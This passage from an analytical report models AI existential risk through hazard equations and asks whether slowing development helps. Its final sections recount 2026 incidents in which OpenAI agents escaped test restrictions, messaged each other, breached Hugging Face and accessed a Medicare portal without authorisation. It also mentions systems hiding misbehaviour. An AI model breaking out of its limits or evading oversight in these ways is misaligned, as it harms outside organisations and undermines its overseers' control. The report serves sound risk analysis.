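Neither model explains why the hazard should rise or fall at a particular rate. Aschenbrenner had tried to do so in an earlier paper that he wrote alone. He circulated it as a draft, also called *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published it as a working paper, *Existential risk and growth* (2020). In it, the economy produces two kinds of goods. Consumption goods bring some danger with them, such as carbon emissions, hazardous biotechnology or more powerful AI. Safety goods reduce the danger, and they include pollution control, laboratory protection and nuclear treaties. With C for total consumption output and Q for total safety output, the hazard rate is

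λ = a × C^ε × Q^(−β),

where a is a constant. (Aschenbrenner writes H for safety output, but H already stands for the cumulative hazard here.) The exponents ε and β show how strongly each kind of output affects the hazard. One percent more consumption raises it by about ε percent, and one percent more safety output lowers it by about β percent. He used totals and not amounts per person because, for example, the danger of nuclear winter depends on how many weapons there are in the world.

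The growth rate of the hazard follows from taking logarithms:

ln λ = ln a + ε ln C − β ln Q.

The rate at which the logarithm of a quantity changes is the quantity's own growth rate. The constant a drops out, and so

growth rate of λ = ε × (growth rate of C) − β × (growth rate of Q).

This is the exponential model again, with the capability rate g equal to ε times the growth rate of consumption and the safeguard rate s equal to β times the growth rate of safety output. If society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, consumption and safety output eventually grow at the same rate, which is the growth rate of output per person plus that of the population. The hazard then grows at (ε − β) times that rate. It falls exponentially to zero if ε is below β, settles at a constant if they are equal, and rises without limit if ε is above β. Aschenbrenner calls ε − β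 the scale effect of existential risk and suggests that it measures, in a sense, how fragile the world is.

For instance, if ε is 1, β is 0.5 and both outputs grow by 3 percent a year, the hazard grows by 1.5 percent a year. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 21 percent in the first century and 72 percent over two centuries. The ten-year example without safeguards also gives 72 percent, because the hazard here starts at one-twentieth of the level and grows at one-twentieth of the rate, over a period 20 times as long.

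A society can also change the share over time. With these exponents, the hazard falls once safety output grows more than twice as fast as consumption. Aschenbrenner argues that this could happen without any special concern for distant generations. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive relatively more, so they move workers and scientists from consumption into safety. For moderate values of the scale effect, the hazard rises and then falls, in an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. If ε exceeds β by too much and research quickly becomes less productive, even this shift may not prevent an eventual catastrophe.

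### Objections to the equation

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that other, equally reasonable assumptions could overturn most of these conclusions. They objected mainly to the hazard equation. Its exponents, ε and β, may not stay constant, for example, because future safety technologies may be much better than today's, or because society may learn to produce the same amount of consumption from less dangerous goods. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, grows by 1.5 percent a year for fifty years and then, once better safety technology exists, falls by 1.5 percent a year, the total risk over all time is 19 percent. Someone who estimated the exponents during the first fifty years and assumed they were permanent would conclude that catastrophe was certain.

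The critics did accept one of the paper's claims as robust, that richer societies would want to spend more on protecting their future. But they doubted that anyone could learn much about humanity's prospects by comparing ε with β, because the importance of that comparison follows from the form of the equation.

A reader raised a different objection in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post that presented Aschenbrenner's draft. If growth stopped for a thousand years, C and Q would stay constant, and so would the hazard in the equation. The reader expected the hazard to drop to near zero, since nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. In Gan's terms, the reader was thinking of step hazard, while the equation contains only state hazard. A commenter replying for the paper agreed that the hazard also depends on "experiments that might go wrong"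 and that the model simplifies this, but guessed that most of the present hazard comes from existing things such as nuclear stockpiles. If the hazard were 1 percent a century, for example, halting growth might lower it to 0.8 percent.

The philosopher David Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for expecting the danger to be temporary, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum digest of his paper on the value of reducing existential risk. But he objected to the model's link between risk and consumption, because the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology and not from how much people consume. Without that link, the model gives no strong reason to think that a richer society will reduce those risks.

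Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply to Thorstad in a footnote, saying they believe their new model withstands his criticism. In this model, technology raises the hazard directly. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction of that maximum it chooses to consume. The hazard therefore grows at α times the growth rate of technology plus β times the growth rate of x. While society makes no sacrifices for safety, x stays at 1 and the hazard rises. Later x falls, and if it falls fast enough, the hazard falls too.

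In their simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year, with α = 1 and β = 2. The hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year and rises for roughly another 25 years, then declines, in the long run by 0.4 percent a year. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. The exponential model gives a similar result. If the hazard grows by 2 percent a year for 25 years, it reaches 0.165 percent a year and adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, H. If it then declines by 0.4 percent a year, it adds another 0.00165/0.004, or 0.41. The total of 0.44 implies a 64 percent chance of survival. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative hazard comes after the peak, so the chance of survival depends mostly on how fast the hazard declines over the following centuries.

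The speed of the hazard's decline is sensitive to the hazard function. In an appendix, the two economists try another function, in which each unit of consumption is dangerous but is guarded by several safety measures. The measures fail independently, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Each extra measure per unit of consumption then multiplies the hazard by the same factor, just as each extra unit of safeguards S does through e^(−S). With the same growth rate and preferences, the hazard declines by 1 percent a year in the long run instead of 0.4 percent. If it declined at that rate from the same peak, the total hazard would be 0.20 instead of 0.44, and the chance of survival would rise from 64 to 82 percent.

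The value of β is also uncertain. The authors chose 2 partly to make the curve easy to see. A rough calculation elsewhere in the appendix starts from an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce the risk over the next decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Spending about 0.06 percent of world consumption would then cut the risk by more than 5 percent, which implies a β above 86.

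Trammell and Aschenbrenner also prove that the rise and fall of the hazard, and the chance of survival, don't depend on their particular equation. They describe a broad class of hazard functions and give conditions under which humanity's chance of survival is positive. This answers part of the criticism, but some functions in the class fail the conditions. Setting α and β both to 1 gives a hazard of A × x, for which the chance of survival is zero, even under the best policy available to their impatient planner and with technology growing exponentially. They also assume that society chooses the best policy. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could change their conclusions, and one reader worried in the forum comments that competition between states would cause such a failure.

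### A floor under the hazard

All the finite totals so far require the hazard to approach zero. Some part of it might be beyond the reach of safeguards, perhaps because no inspection system catches everything or because somebody will always be willing to misuse a powerful AI. Call this part f, a constant hazard that remains when everything else has gone. If safeguards outpace capability, the hazard rate is then

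λ(t) = f + λ0 e^(−(s − g)t),

and the cumulative hazard is

H(T) = fT + λ0 (1 − e^(−(s − g)T)) / (s − g).

The second term still approaches λ0/(s − g), but fT grows without limit. The total is therefore infinite for any positive f, and the long-run chance of survival is zero.

The size of f has a large effect on long-term risk. In the example in which s is 0.6, adding a floor of 0.001 a year raises the chance of catastrophe over ten years only from 6.1 to 7.1 percent. Over a century, the chance rises from 6.4 to 15 percent, and over a thousand years it reaches 66 percent. After ten years, the reducible part of the hazard falls below the floor, so stronger safeguards of the same kind can do little to lower the risk from then on. Raising s to 0.9 from the start would lower the thousand-year risk by about one percentage point, to 64 percent, while halving the floor would lower it to 43 percent.

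Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards also set a minimum level of extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the long record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals to estimate that the annual chance of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000. At that upper bound, natural causes add about a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk over a century, and reaching even odds of extinction takes some 600,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural causes out, so their chance of survival is the chance that humanity never destroys itself.

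The hazard can also level off above zero because people who could afford to lower it further would rather consume more. In their model, willingness to pay for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls exponentially in the long run. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the total hazard over all time finite. If γ is below 1, consumption stays so attractive that the hazard settles at a constant level. Changing γ from 1.5 to 0.5 in their simulation, with everything else unchanged, would make that level half a percent a year, which gives about a 50% chance of catastrophe every 140 years. They consider a γ above 1 the better match for the economic evidence.

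## Does slower AI development lengthen the danger or reduce it?

This report has so far treated the pace of AI development as fixed, but governments and companies could try to slow it, usually in the hope of gaining time to build safeguards. A slower pace also means more years with AI systems that are already dangerous, which could raise the total risk. Whether it does depends partly on where the hazard comes from.

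### Two sources of hazard

State hazard is the danger of having AI of a given capability in the world. It grows with time, because a deployed system can act against its developers' intentions for as long as it is in use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It grows with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. Gan compares the two to the dangers of a climbing expedition, where each day spent high on the mountain carries some risk and so does each stretch climbed. Camping halfway up for a week adds only the first kind of risk.

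Gan credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who call step hazard "transition risk", also credit Bostrom with an informal version of their main point, that getting through dangerous states faster can lower the total danger. Nuclear stockpiles are a clear case of state hazard because they can cause a catastrophe in any year they exist. An experiment in a virology lab is closer to step hazard. AI could involve both. A system that escapes control during its first training run would fall under step hazard, and one that fails after three years of ordinary use would fall under state hazard.

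### Adding up by capability level

Let F be the level of AI capability and v the pace at which it rises, in units per year. If h(F) is the state hazard per year at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, the hazard rate before any safeguards is

λ = h(F) + k(F) × v.

Faster development makes the second term larger, but it also ends sooner. To see how these effects balance, we can add up the hazard by capability level instead of by month. As long as capability keeps rising, it passes each level exactly once, and a small gain dF takes dF/v years. Multiplying the hazard rate by that time gives

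H = ∫ [h(F)/v + k(F)] dF,

where the integral runs from the lowest capability in the dangerous range to the highest. The pace has cancelled out of the step term and now divides the state term. Halving the pace at every level therefore doubles the total state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged.

For example, suppose the state hazard is 0.02 a year throughout the range and the step hazard totals 0.10. If development takes five years, the state hazard adds up to 0.10, so the total hazard H is 0.20 and the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. If development takes ten years, the state hazard adds up to 0.20 and the step hazard is still 0.10, so H is 0.30 and the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent.

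This comparison assumes that the danger ends once capability reaches the top of the range, perhaps because AI at that level is reliably safe or can protect people from weaker systems. If the state hazard stayed at 0.02 a year instead, the fast world would face it for another five years, and H would be 0.30 in both worlds by year ten. The slow world would be safer until then, with an H of 0.15 at year five against 0.20 in the fast world. So the argument that slowing down lengthens the danger works only if the hazard falls once capability reaches the top of the range.

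### Why faster progress could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed, set out in the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, starts from a model with state hazard alone. The hazard rate is a function δ(A) of the overall level of technology, A, which rises without limit. "Technology" here covers protective knowledge as well as dangerous knowledge, so a given level might include both the ability to engineer pathogens and the ability to detect new diseases early. The hazard can rise or fall as A rises. Adding it up by level gives

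H = ∫ δ(A)/v dA,

from today's technology onwards. Whatever shape δ has, a faster pace at some level makes that level's contribution smaller. If technology jumps straight from one level to a higher one, the effect is to cut a slice out of the graph of the hazard rate and move everything after the slice forward in time.

In this model, such an acceleration moves people faster through dangerous levels of technology that they would have had to pass through anyway. They might well think it had made the world more dangerous, because if the hazard is still rising with technology, they reach the worse levels sooner and the hazard rate over the next few years goes up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that somebody who cares mainly about the short term could still have a reason to slow down.

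The gain from a single jump can be modest. In their simulation, in which humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, a sudden jump equal to ten years of technological progress lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A lasting change has a larger effect. Doubling the pace at every level halves the cumulative hazard, which on its own would raise the chance of survival from 65 to 81 percent.

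All this assumes that H is finite. If it is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference in the long run, but a permanent one sometimes can. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.02/A a year and A starts at 1. If A grows by 0.02 a year, the hazard rate falls, but so slowly that H grows without limit, and the chance of survival drops to a third after a century and about 5 percent after a thousand years. If A instead grows by 2 percent a year, which is initially the same pace, H never exceeds 1 and the chance of survival never falls below 37 percent. At 4 percent a year, it never falls below 61 percent.

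Permanent stagnation is the opposite extreme. If technology stops at a level where the hazard is positive, the same hazard applies every year, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. At 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after 693 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a return to the world of 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of modern biotechnology again. If the world were reset often enough, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

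Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on stagnation in a December 2025 revision of their paper. They argue that the existing literature mostly treats stagnation as perfectly safe, even though some risky technology already exists. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk.

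The proof of certain catastrophe concerns a stop that lasts forever. It doesn't support the broader conclusion of 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the revised paper, that pausing when danger already exists doesn't reduce it and only adds exposure. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a two-year pause adds 0.002 to the cumulative hazard, H. A world with a 65 percent chance of survival has about 0.43 of cumulative hazard ahead of it, so using the pause to lower that by half a percent would offset the added hazard.

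### Wealth and the response to danger

The argument requires a reason to expect the hazard to fall eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one in their policy model, where the hazard rises, then falls as richer societies give up more consumption for safety. Acceleration also lowers risk in this model through two other channels.

Faster development can reduce the danger partly because it makes society richer sooner, and a richer society chooses stricter safety policies. The short-run effect depends on whether society has begun to make sacrifices for safety. In a simulation, a sudden 22 percent rise in technology before the sacrifices begin raises the hazard rate by 22 percent. After they begin, the same rise leads to policies strict enough to lower the hazard rate by about 4 percent.

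The other channel is expectations. People who expect faster growth have more to lose from a catastrophe, so it is worth giving up more consumption to avoid one even before the extra growth happens. Neither channel requires a planner who cares much about distant generations. Slow growth weakens both. With the simulation's values, if technology grew as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, humanity would have some chance of lasting survival only if k were above 5.

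It is far from certain that the hazard falls for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so faster growth raises the hazard. If the hazard rate is 0.001 times that logarithm, starting from zero, growth of 3 percent a year gives a 3.7 percent risk over fifty years, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

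This is still a state hazard, so the total risk is still a sum over levels. By the time consumption reaches 4.5 times its starting level, the slow world has accumulated a 3.7 percent risk over fifty years, while the fast world has accumulated only 0.4 percent over five. The fast world is safer at any given level of consumption but more dangerous at any given date. Because the hazard never falls again, there is no safe level to reach sooner by growing faster, so the comparison by date is the one that matters to the people alive at the time.

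Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can also bring catastrophe closer in their model if the hazard levels off above zero. A society that stopped growing early, when the annual hazard was 0.1 percent, would last a thousand years on average, while one that grew quickly until the hazard settled at 0.5 percent would last about two hundred.

### What has to speed up together

For AI policy, the argument's most important limit is that it applies only to balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it does not cover speeding up some technologies without the others. Supporting vaccine research while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce the danger more than speeding up or slowing down all of biology. In their power-law example, catastrophe becomes certain when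 technology accelerates but safety policy keeps to its own schedule.

Most proposals to slow AI are selective in this way. They would hold back frontier capability while the rest of science, including safety research, continued. The theorem about balanced acceleration therefore does not show that these proposals would raise the risk, or support speeding up AI capability alone. To judge how either policy would affect the risk, one would have to know how much of the protection advances with AI capability.

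The two economists also say their result isn't an argument against regulating how people use risky technology, since growth reduces risk in their model partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. They direct this point at readers of the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and other reactions to calls for heavy AI regulation. They advise people concerned only with survival to welcome technological progress in general, and to support measures against particular risks when these are well targeted and do little to slow broader progress. Slowing the most dangerous part of AI development could qualify, depending on how much else it slowed.

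### When the pace itself adds danger

The sum over levels also assumes that step hazard does not depend on speed. Ten experiments run at once might be more dangerous than the same ten run one after another, because nobody learns from the first before starting the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making step hazard per year proportional to v^ζ, where ζ measures how sharply the danger rises with speed. Dividing by v to convert years into levels makes step hazard per level proportional to v^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as before. Faster development lowers the total step hazard if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

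When ζ is above 1, faster development lowers the total state hazard but raises the total step hazard, so an intermediate pace may be safest. If ζ = 2 and the step hazard still totals 0.10 when development takes five years, then development that takes T years has a total state hazard of 0.02T and a total step hazard of 0.5/T.

| Length of development | State hazard | Step hazard | Catastrophe probability |
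|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 5 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 20 years | 0.40 | 0.025 | 35% |

The safest length in this example is five years, but it would be ten with a quarter of the state hazard. More generally, according to a passage 2PM quotes from the December 2025 version, when the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. How far above zero is an empirical question, and the rate could be very low if nearly all the danger of AI came from the steps.

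Policy also changes the threshold. Once society is already sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration in the 2024 model lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β is the response of the hazard to those sacrifices and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. It rises because greater danger per year leads to stricter policy per year, and the same policy protects against every experiment then under way. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether one laboratory or ten are doing risky research. But some protections, such as safety equipment, must be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their equation exaggerates the advantage of acceleration for this reason, and they do not present the model as a thorough study of step hazard.

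### How long to run AI

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth from AI against the chance that it kills everyone. In the simplest form of the model, society chooses how many years, T, to run AI. While AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a constant hazard δ of extinction. When society switches it off, consumption stays where it is and the danger ends. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), and consumption ends up at e^(gT) times its starting level.

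One more year of AI is worth having if the extra consumption is worth more than the added chance of losing everything. Over a short interval dt, consumption rises by a fraction g dt, and people lose the whole value of their future lives with probability δ dt. Society should therefore stop when

value of a year of life / value of a year's consumption = g/δ.

The ratio on the left rises as people become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. How soon it reaches g/δ depends on γ. Suppose g is 10 percent a year, δ is 1 percent a year, and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. Society should stop when the ratio reaches ten. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached 33 percent. If γ is 2, it takes about four and a half years, and the chance of extinction is 4.4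 percent.

The answer also changes a lot if AI extends life as well as raising consumption. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that halving mortality would raise the existential risk people are willing to accept from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, so even cautious people would have a reason to continue developing AI.

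In Jones's model, more years of AI mean more progress, whereas in the five-year and ten-year example the endpoint was fixed and more years meant slower progress towards it. If AI development went twice as fast and the hazard per year also doubled, society would reach the same consumption in half the time, at the same total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore class Jones's model as a step-hazard model with ζ = 1, in which the speed of development before the stopping point does not affect cumulative risk.

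They differ from Jones over what happens afterwards. If switching off frontier AI left a state hazard of even 0.1 percent a year, from existing models or anything else, the risk over the following century would be about 10 percent. That is more than twice the risk the patient γ = 2 society accepted while running AI.

### Safeguards that grow with time or with capability

None of this yet includes safeguards that accumulate while development is going on. Return to the example with 0.02 a year of state hazard and 0.10 of step hazard in total, and suppose that safeguards S grow by 0.4 a year of calendar time. Development at an even pace over T years spreads the step hazard at 0.10/T a year, so

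H = (0.02 + 0.10/T) × (1 − e^(−0.4T)) / 0.4.

The total hazard is 0.086 for T = 5, or an 8.3 percent chance of catastrophe, and 0.074 for T = 10, or 7.1 percent. State hazard rises slightly, from 0.043 to 0.049, because it accumulates over more years. But step hazard falls by more, from 0.043 to 0.025, because people take the later steps with more protection in place.

Now suppose that safeguards depend on capability, for example because researchers can learn to control a powerful system only by studying one. Safeguards then grow by 0.4 for each fifth of the capability range and reach 2 at either pace. If development takes five years, the result is the same as before. If it takes ten, each capability level has the same protection as in the five-year case but lasts twice as long, so the state hazard doubles.

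| Catastrophe probability | Development takes 5 years | Development takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 18.1% | 25.9% |
| Safeguards grow with calendar time | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Safeguards grow with capability | 8.3% | 12.2% |

Whether slowing down helps in this example depends on how safeguards accumulate. The same distinction matters in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work. They point out that when policy depends only on the level of technology, their model reduces to the one with state hazard alone, where faster development is safer. When policy follows its own schedule, acceleration can raise or lower the risk.

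Even safeguards that grow with calendar time have to grow quickly for slower development to reduce the risk. In the example, taking ten years instead of five reduces it only if they grow by more than about 0.22 a year, which would halve the hazard about every three years. If safeguards grow by 0.4 a year in the fast world, partly with calendar time and partly with AI progress, about two-thirds of that growth has to come from calendar time for the slower pace to break even.

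These thresholds would be lower if AI became more dangerous as it became more capable. Suppose the state hazard rises steadily from zero to 0.04 a year, so its average is still 0.02. If safeguards grow by 0.4 a year, slower development then lowers even the total state hazard, from 0.030 to 0.023. AI spends more years at each level of capability, but safeguards are much stronger by the time it reaches the most dangerous levels.

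Real safeguards are probably a mixture, with some depending mainly on time and others more on AI capability. Laws, inspection systems and secure data centres take time to set up, and faster AI progress does not obviously speed this up. Technical safety research depends more on what there is to study and on how much of the work AI can do. Gan reports the view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that safety researchers now achieve much more than they could a few years earlier, thanks to current models. In Gan's own model, knowledge accumulates every month at a rate that can depend on capability. A slower pace therefore still means more knowledge at each level of capability, provided that researchers keep working, and the model's calibrated scenario favours using delay for safety research.

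In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a complete pause stops step hazard. State hazard continues while capability is frozen, though it falls as safety knowledge grows. A two-year pause halfway through the five-year example would lower the risk from 8.3 to 8.0 percent if safeguards kept growing by 0.4 a year. The same pause before the first step would lower it to 6.4 percent, because the extra protection would apply to the whole range. If safeguards grew only with capability, they would not improve during the halfway pause, and two more years of state hazard would raise the risk to 9.6 percent.

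## What does a late start to the response cost?

In most of the examples so far, safeguards accumulate from the first day. In practice, people may spend years noticing a danger, arguing about it and passing laws, while AI systems keep improving. To include this delay, the exponential model needs one more quantity, the response start τ (tau), which is the date when safeguards begin to accumulate at the faster, deliberate rate.

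### The hazard before and after the response

Before the response, the hazard grows at rate g, so it has reached λ0e^(gτ) by the time the response starts. After that, safeguards push it down at rate s while capability still pushes it up at rate g:

λ(t) = λ0 e^(gτ) × e^(−(s − g)(t − τ)), for t later than τ.

If a few safeguards accumulate without a deliberate response, g is the growth left after subtracting their effect, and s is what the response adds.

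The cumulative hazard has two parts. The area under the rising curve is λ0(e^(gτ) − 1)/g. The area under the falling curve comes from the formula for an immediate response, with a higher starting hazard and a shorter period. Together they give

H(T) = λ0 (e^(gτ) − 1)/g + λ0 e^(gτ) (1 − e^(−(s − g)(T − τ)))/(s − g).

The results below use the same numbers as before (a starting hazard of 0.02 a year, g = 0.3 and s = 0.6).

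| Response start | Hazard at that date, per year | H before the response | H from then to year 10 | Catastrophe within 10 years | Catastrophe at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.063 | 6% | 6% |
| Year 3 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.144 | 21% | 23% |
| Year 6 | 0.121 | 0.337 | 0.282 | 46% | 52% |
| Never | – | 1.272 | – | 72% | 100% |

In the first three rows, the response is equally strong and only its start date differs. Delaying it by six years raises the ten-year risk from 6 percent to 46 percent.

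### Two costs of waiting

Delay adds to the risk in two ways. First, people are exposed to the hazard before they act. In the three-year case this exposure is 0.097, which by itself means a 9 percent chance of catastrophe. Second, the response starts from a higher hazard. Three years of growth multiply the hazard by 2.46, so every later hazard is 2.46 times as high as it would be if the same response had started from 0.02. Without that growth, the seven years after the response starts would add 0.059 to H instead of 0.144.

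People deciding what to do in year three can't change the risk they have already run. If they have escaped catastrophe so far, they face a 13 percent risk over the next seven years if they respond at once, and 41 percent if they wait until year six. They also learn little about the hazard from having survived. In this example, 91 percent of worlds get through the first three years unharmed, so people in most worlds could conclude that waiting had done no harm.

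The two costs are easiest to compare for a short extra delay, dτ. It adds λ(τ)dτ of exposure. It also raises the whole later hazard by a fraction g dτ, and over all time that later hazard adds up to λ(τ)/(s − g). The total cost is therefore

λ(τ) dτ × (1 + g/(s − g)) = λ(τ) dτ × s/(s − g).

When s is 0.6, the higher starting hazard and the exposure during the delay add equally to H. One more month of delay adds 0.003 to H at the beginning and 0.020 in year six. When s is only 0.35, the higher starting hazard adds six times as much as the exposure, because a weak response takes a long time to bring the hazard back down. A late start therefore does the most harm when the response is only just strong enough to outpace capability.

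A stronger response can make up for some of the lost time. Doubling s to 1.2 lowers the ten-year risk for a year-three start from 21 to 14 percent. But a much weaker response, with s at 0.45, would have kept the risk to 10 percent if it had begun on the first day. After a delay of about two years and three months, even a response that ends all danger immediately can't hold the ten-year risk to 6 percent, because the risk accumulated by then already exceeds that level.

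All of this assumes that AI development continues at the same pace during the delay. The best date for a pause is a separate question because a pause also changes g.

### Waiting for a warning

The formula doesn't explain why a response would start in year three rather than year six. People might act after an incident frightens them, as Carlsmith expected them to. Suppose non-fatal incidents, or warnings, always arrive w times as often as catastrophes, so that when the hazard rate is λ(t), the warning rate is wλ(t).

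As in the race between correction and catastrophe, the chance that a warning comes first is its share of the combined rate, wλ/(wλ + λ), and λ cancels:

P(the first event is a warning) = w/(1 + w).

This result doesn't depend on the level of the hazard or how it changes over time. With nine warnings per catastrophe, the first event will be a warning 90 percent of the time, provided that an event occurs. With w warnings per catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe with no earlier warning is at most 1/(1 + w).

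If the response in the ten-year example starts as soon as the first warning comes, the total risk is the average risk over all the dates on which that warning could come.

| Warnings per catastrophe, w | First event is a warning | Catastrophe within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 9 | 90% | 21% |
| 99 | 99% | 8% |

With nine warnings per catastrophe, the risk is about the same as if the response were certain to start in year three. Nearly half of that risk comes from cases where the catastrophe happens without any warning. In the rest, people respond to a warning, but a catastrophe happens before the hazard has fallen far enough. If they take a year to act on the warning, the risk rises from 21 to 28 percent.

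The result depends on w staying constant, which it may not. More capable systems might hide their misbehaviour better, or developers might fix the small, visible failures and leave the large ones that nobody has seen. Suppose warnings keep arriving at their initial rate of 0.18 a year while the hazard grows. The ratio w then falls from 9 to about 0.45 by year ten, and the chance that a catastrophe comes first within the decade is 26 percent instead of 10. Someone who estimated w from the first year's incidents could not predict this fall.

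People also have to act on the warning. If each warning has only a one-in-three chance of starting the response, nine warnings per catastrophe count as only three, and the chance that an effective warning comes first falls from 90 to 75 percent. In general, w has to be multiplied by the share of warnings that lead to action, which limits how reassuring a long list of minor incidents can be. Cappelen and colleagues expected small accidents to be common but unlikely to bring about a ban, so counting more of them raises w but lowers the share that lead to action.

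### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Several incidents in 2026 left detailed records of how long people took to respond. None came close to a catastrophe in the sense used here, so they count as warnings. In July, agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with computer tools, were in an internal test that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

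In a technical report published in August, OpenAI dated the events that led up to this. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, they opened a security incident, took the affected service offline and spent two days putting restrictions in place. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

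Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the following day, but only as a customer asking whether the incident affected its own data. Responders began stopping the tests within about five and a half hours of a further alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and began containment, and on 21 July it told the public. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

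The response took hours when counted from the alert of 19 July, nine days when counted from the start of the intrusion to containment, and 55 days when counted from the first signs in May. The 55-day figure is arguably the right one for the model, because staff had seen warnings before any outside company was harmed and those warnings had not led to a lasting response. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

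The restrictions of early July also show why starting a response is not the same as lowering the hazard. OpenAI acted within a day of the alert on 5 July, but the intrusion began six days later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a progress report on a model then awaiting release, describes a later, broader response to the incident, in which the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August, 39 days after it had connected its agents to the intrusion. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

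The warning was not the only reason for this response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to both the incident itself and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In the model's terms, the hazard was visibly rising when the warning came, and some of the response might have happened anyway.

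These dates show how quickly OpenAI began to act, but estimating s requires other evidence. In a test OpenAI based on the incident, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of trials, and Astra did so in none. That is a real difference in behaviour, but OpenAI ran the test itself and covered only one kind of misconduct, and the two models differ in much besides the response to the incident. OpenAI also rates Astra as considerably more capable at cyberattacks than its predecessor. A safer disposition raises S and greater capability raises the hazard, and the test doesn't measure which effect is larger outside the test environment.

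### The Medicare portal

The lags were much longer in the other well-documented case. On 19 June, Australian time (18 June in some accounts), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government later published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to assemble a timeline.

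OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

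| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' involvement | 20 July (day 9) | by 12 August (day 54) |
| OpenAI notifies the organisation affected | 20 July (day 9) | 10 September (day 83) |
| Main containment step | 20 July (day 9) | 15 September (day 88) |

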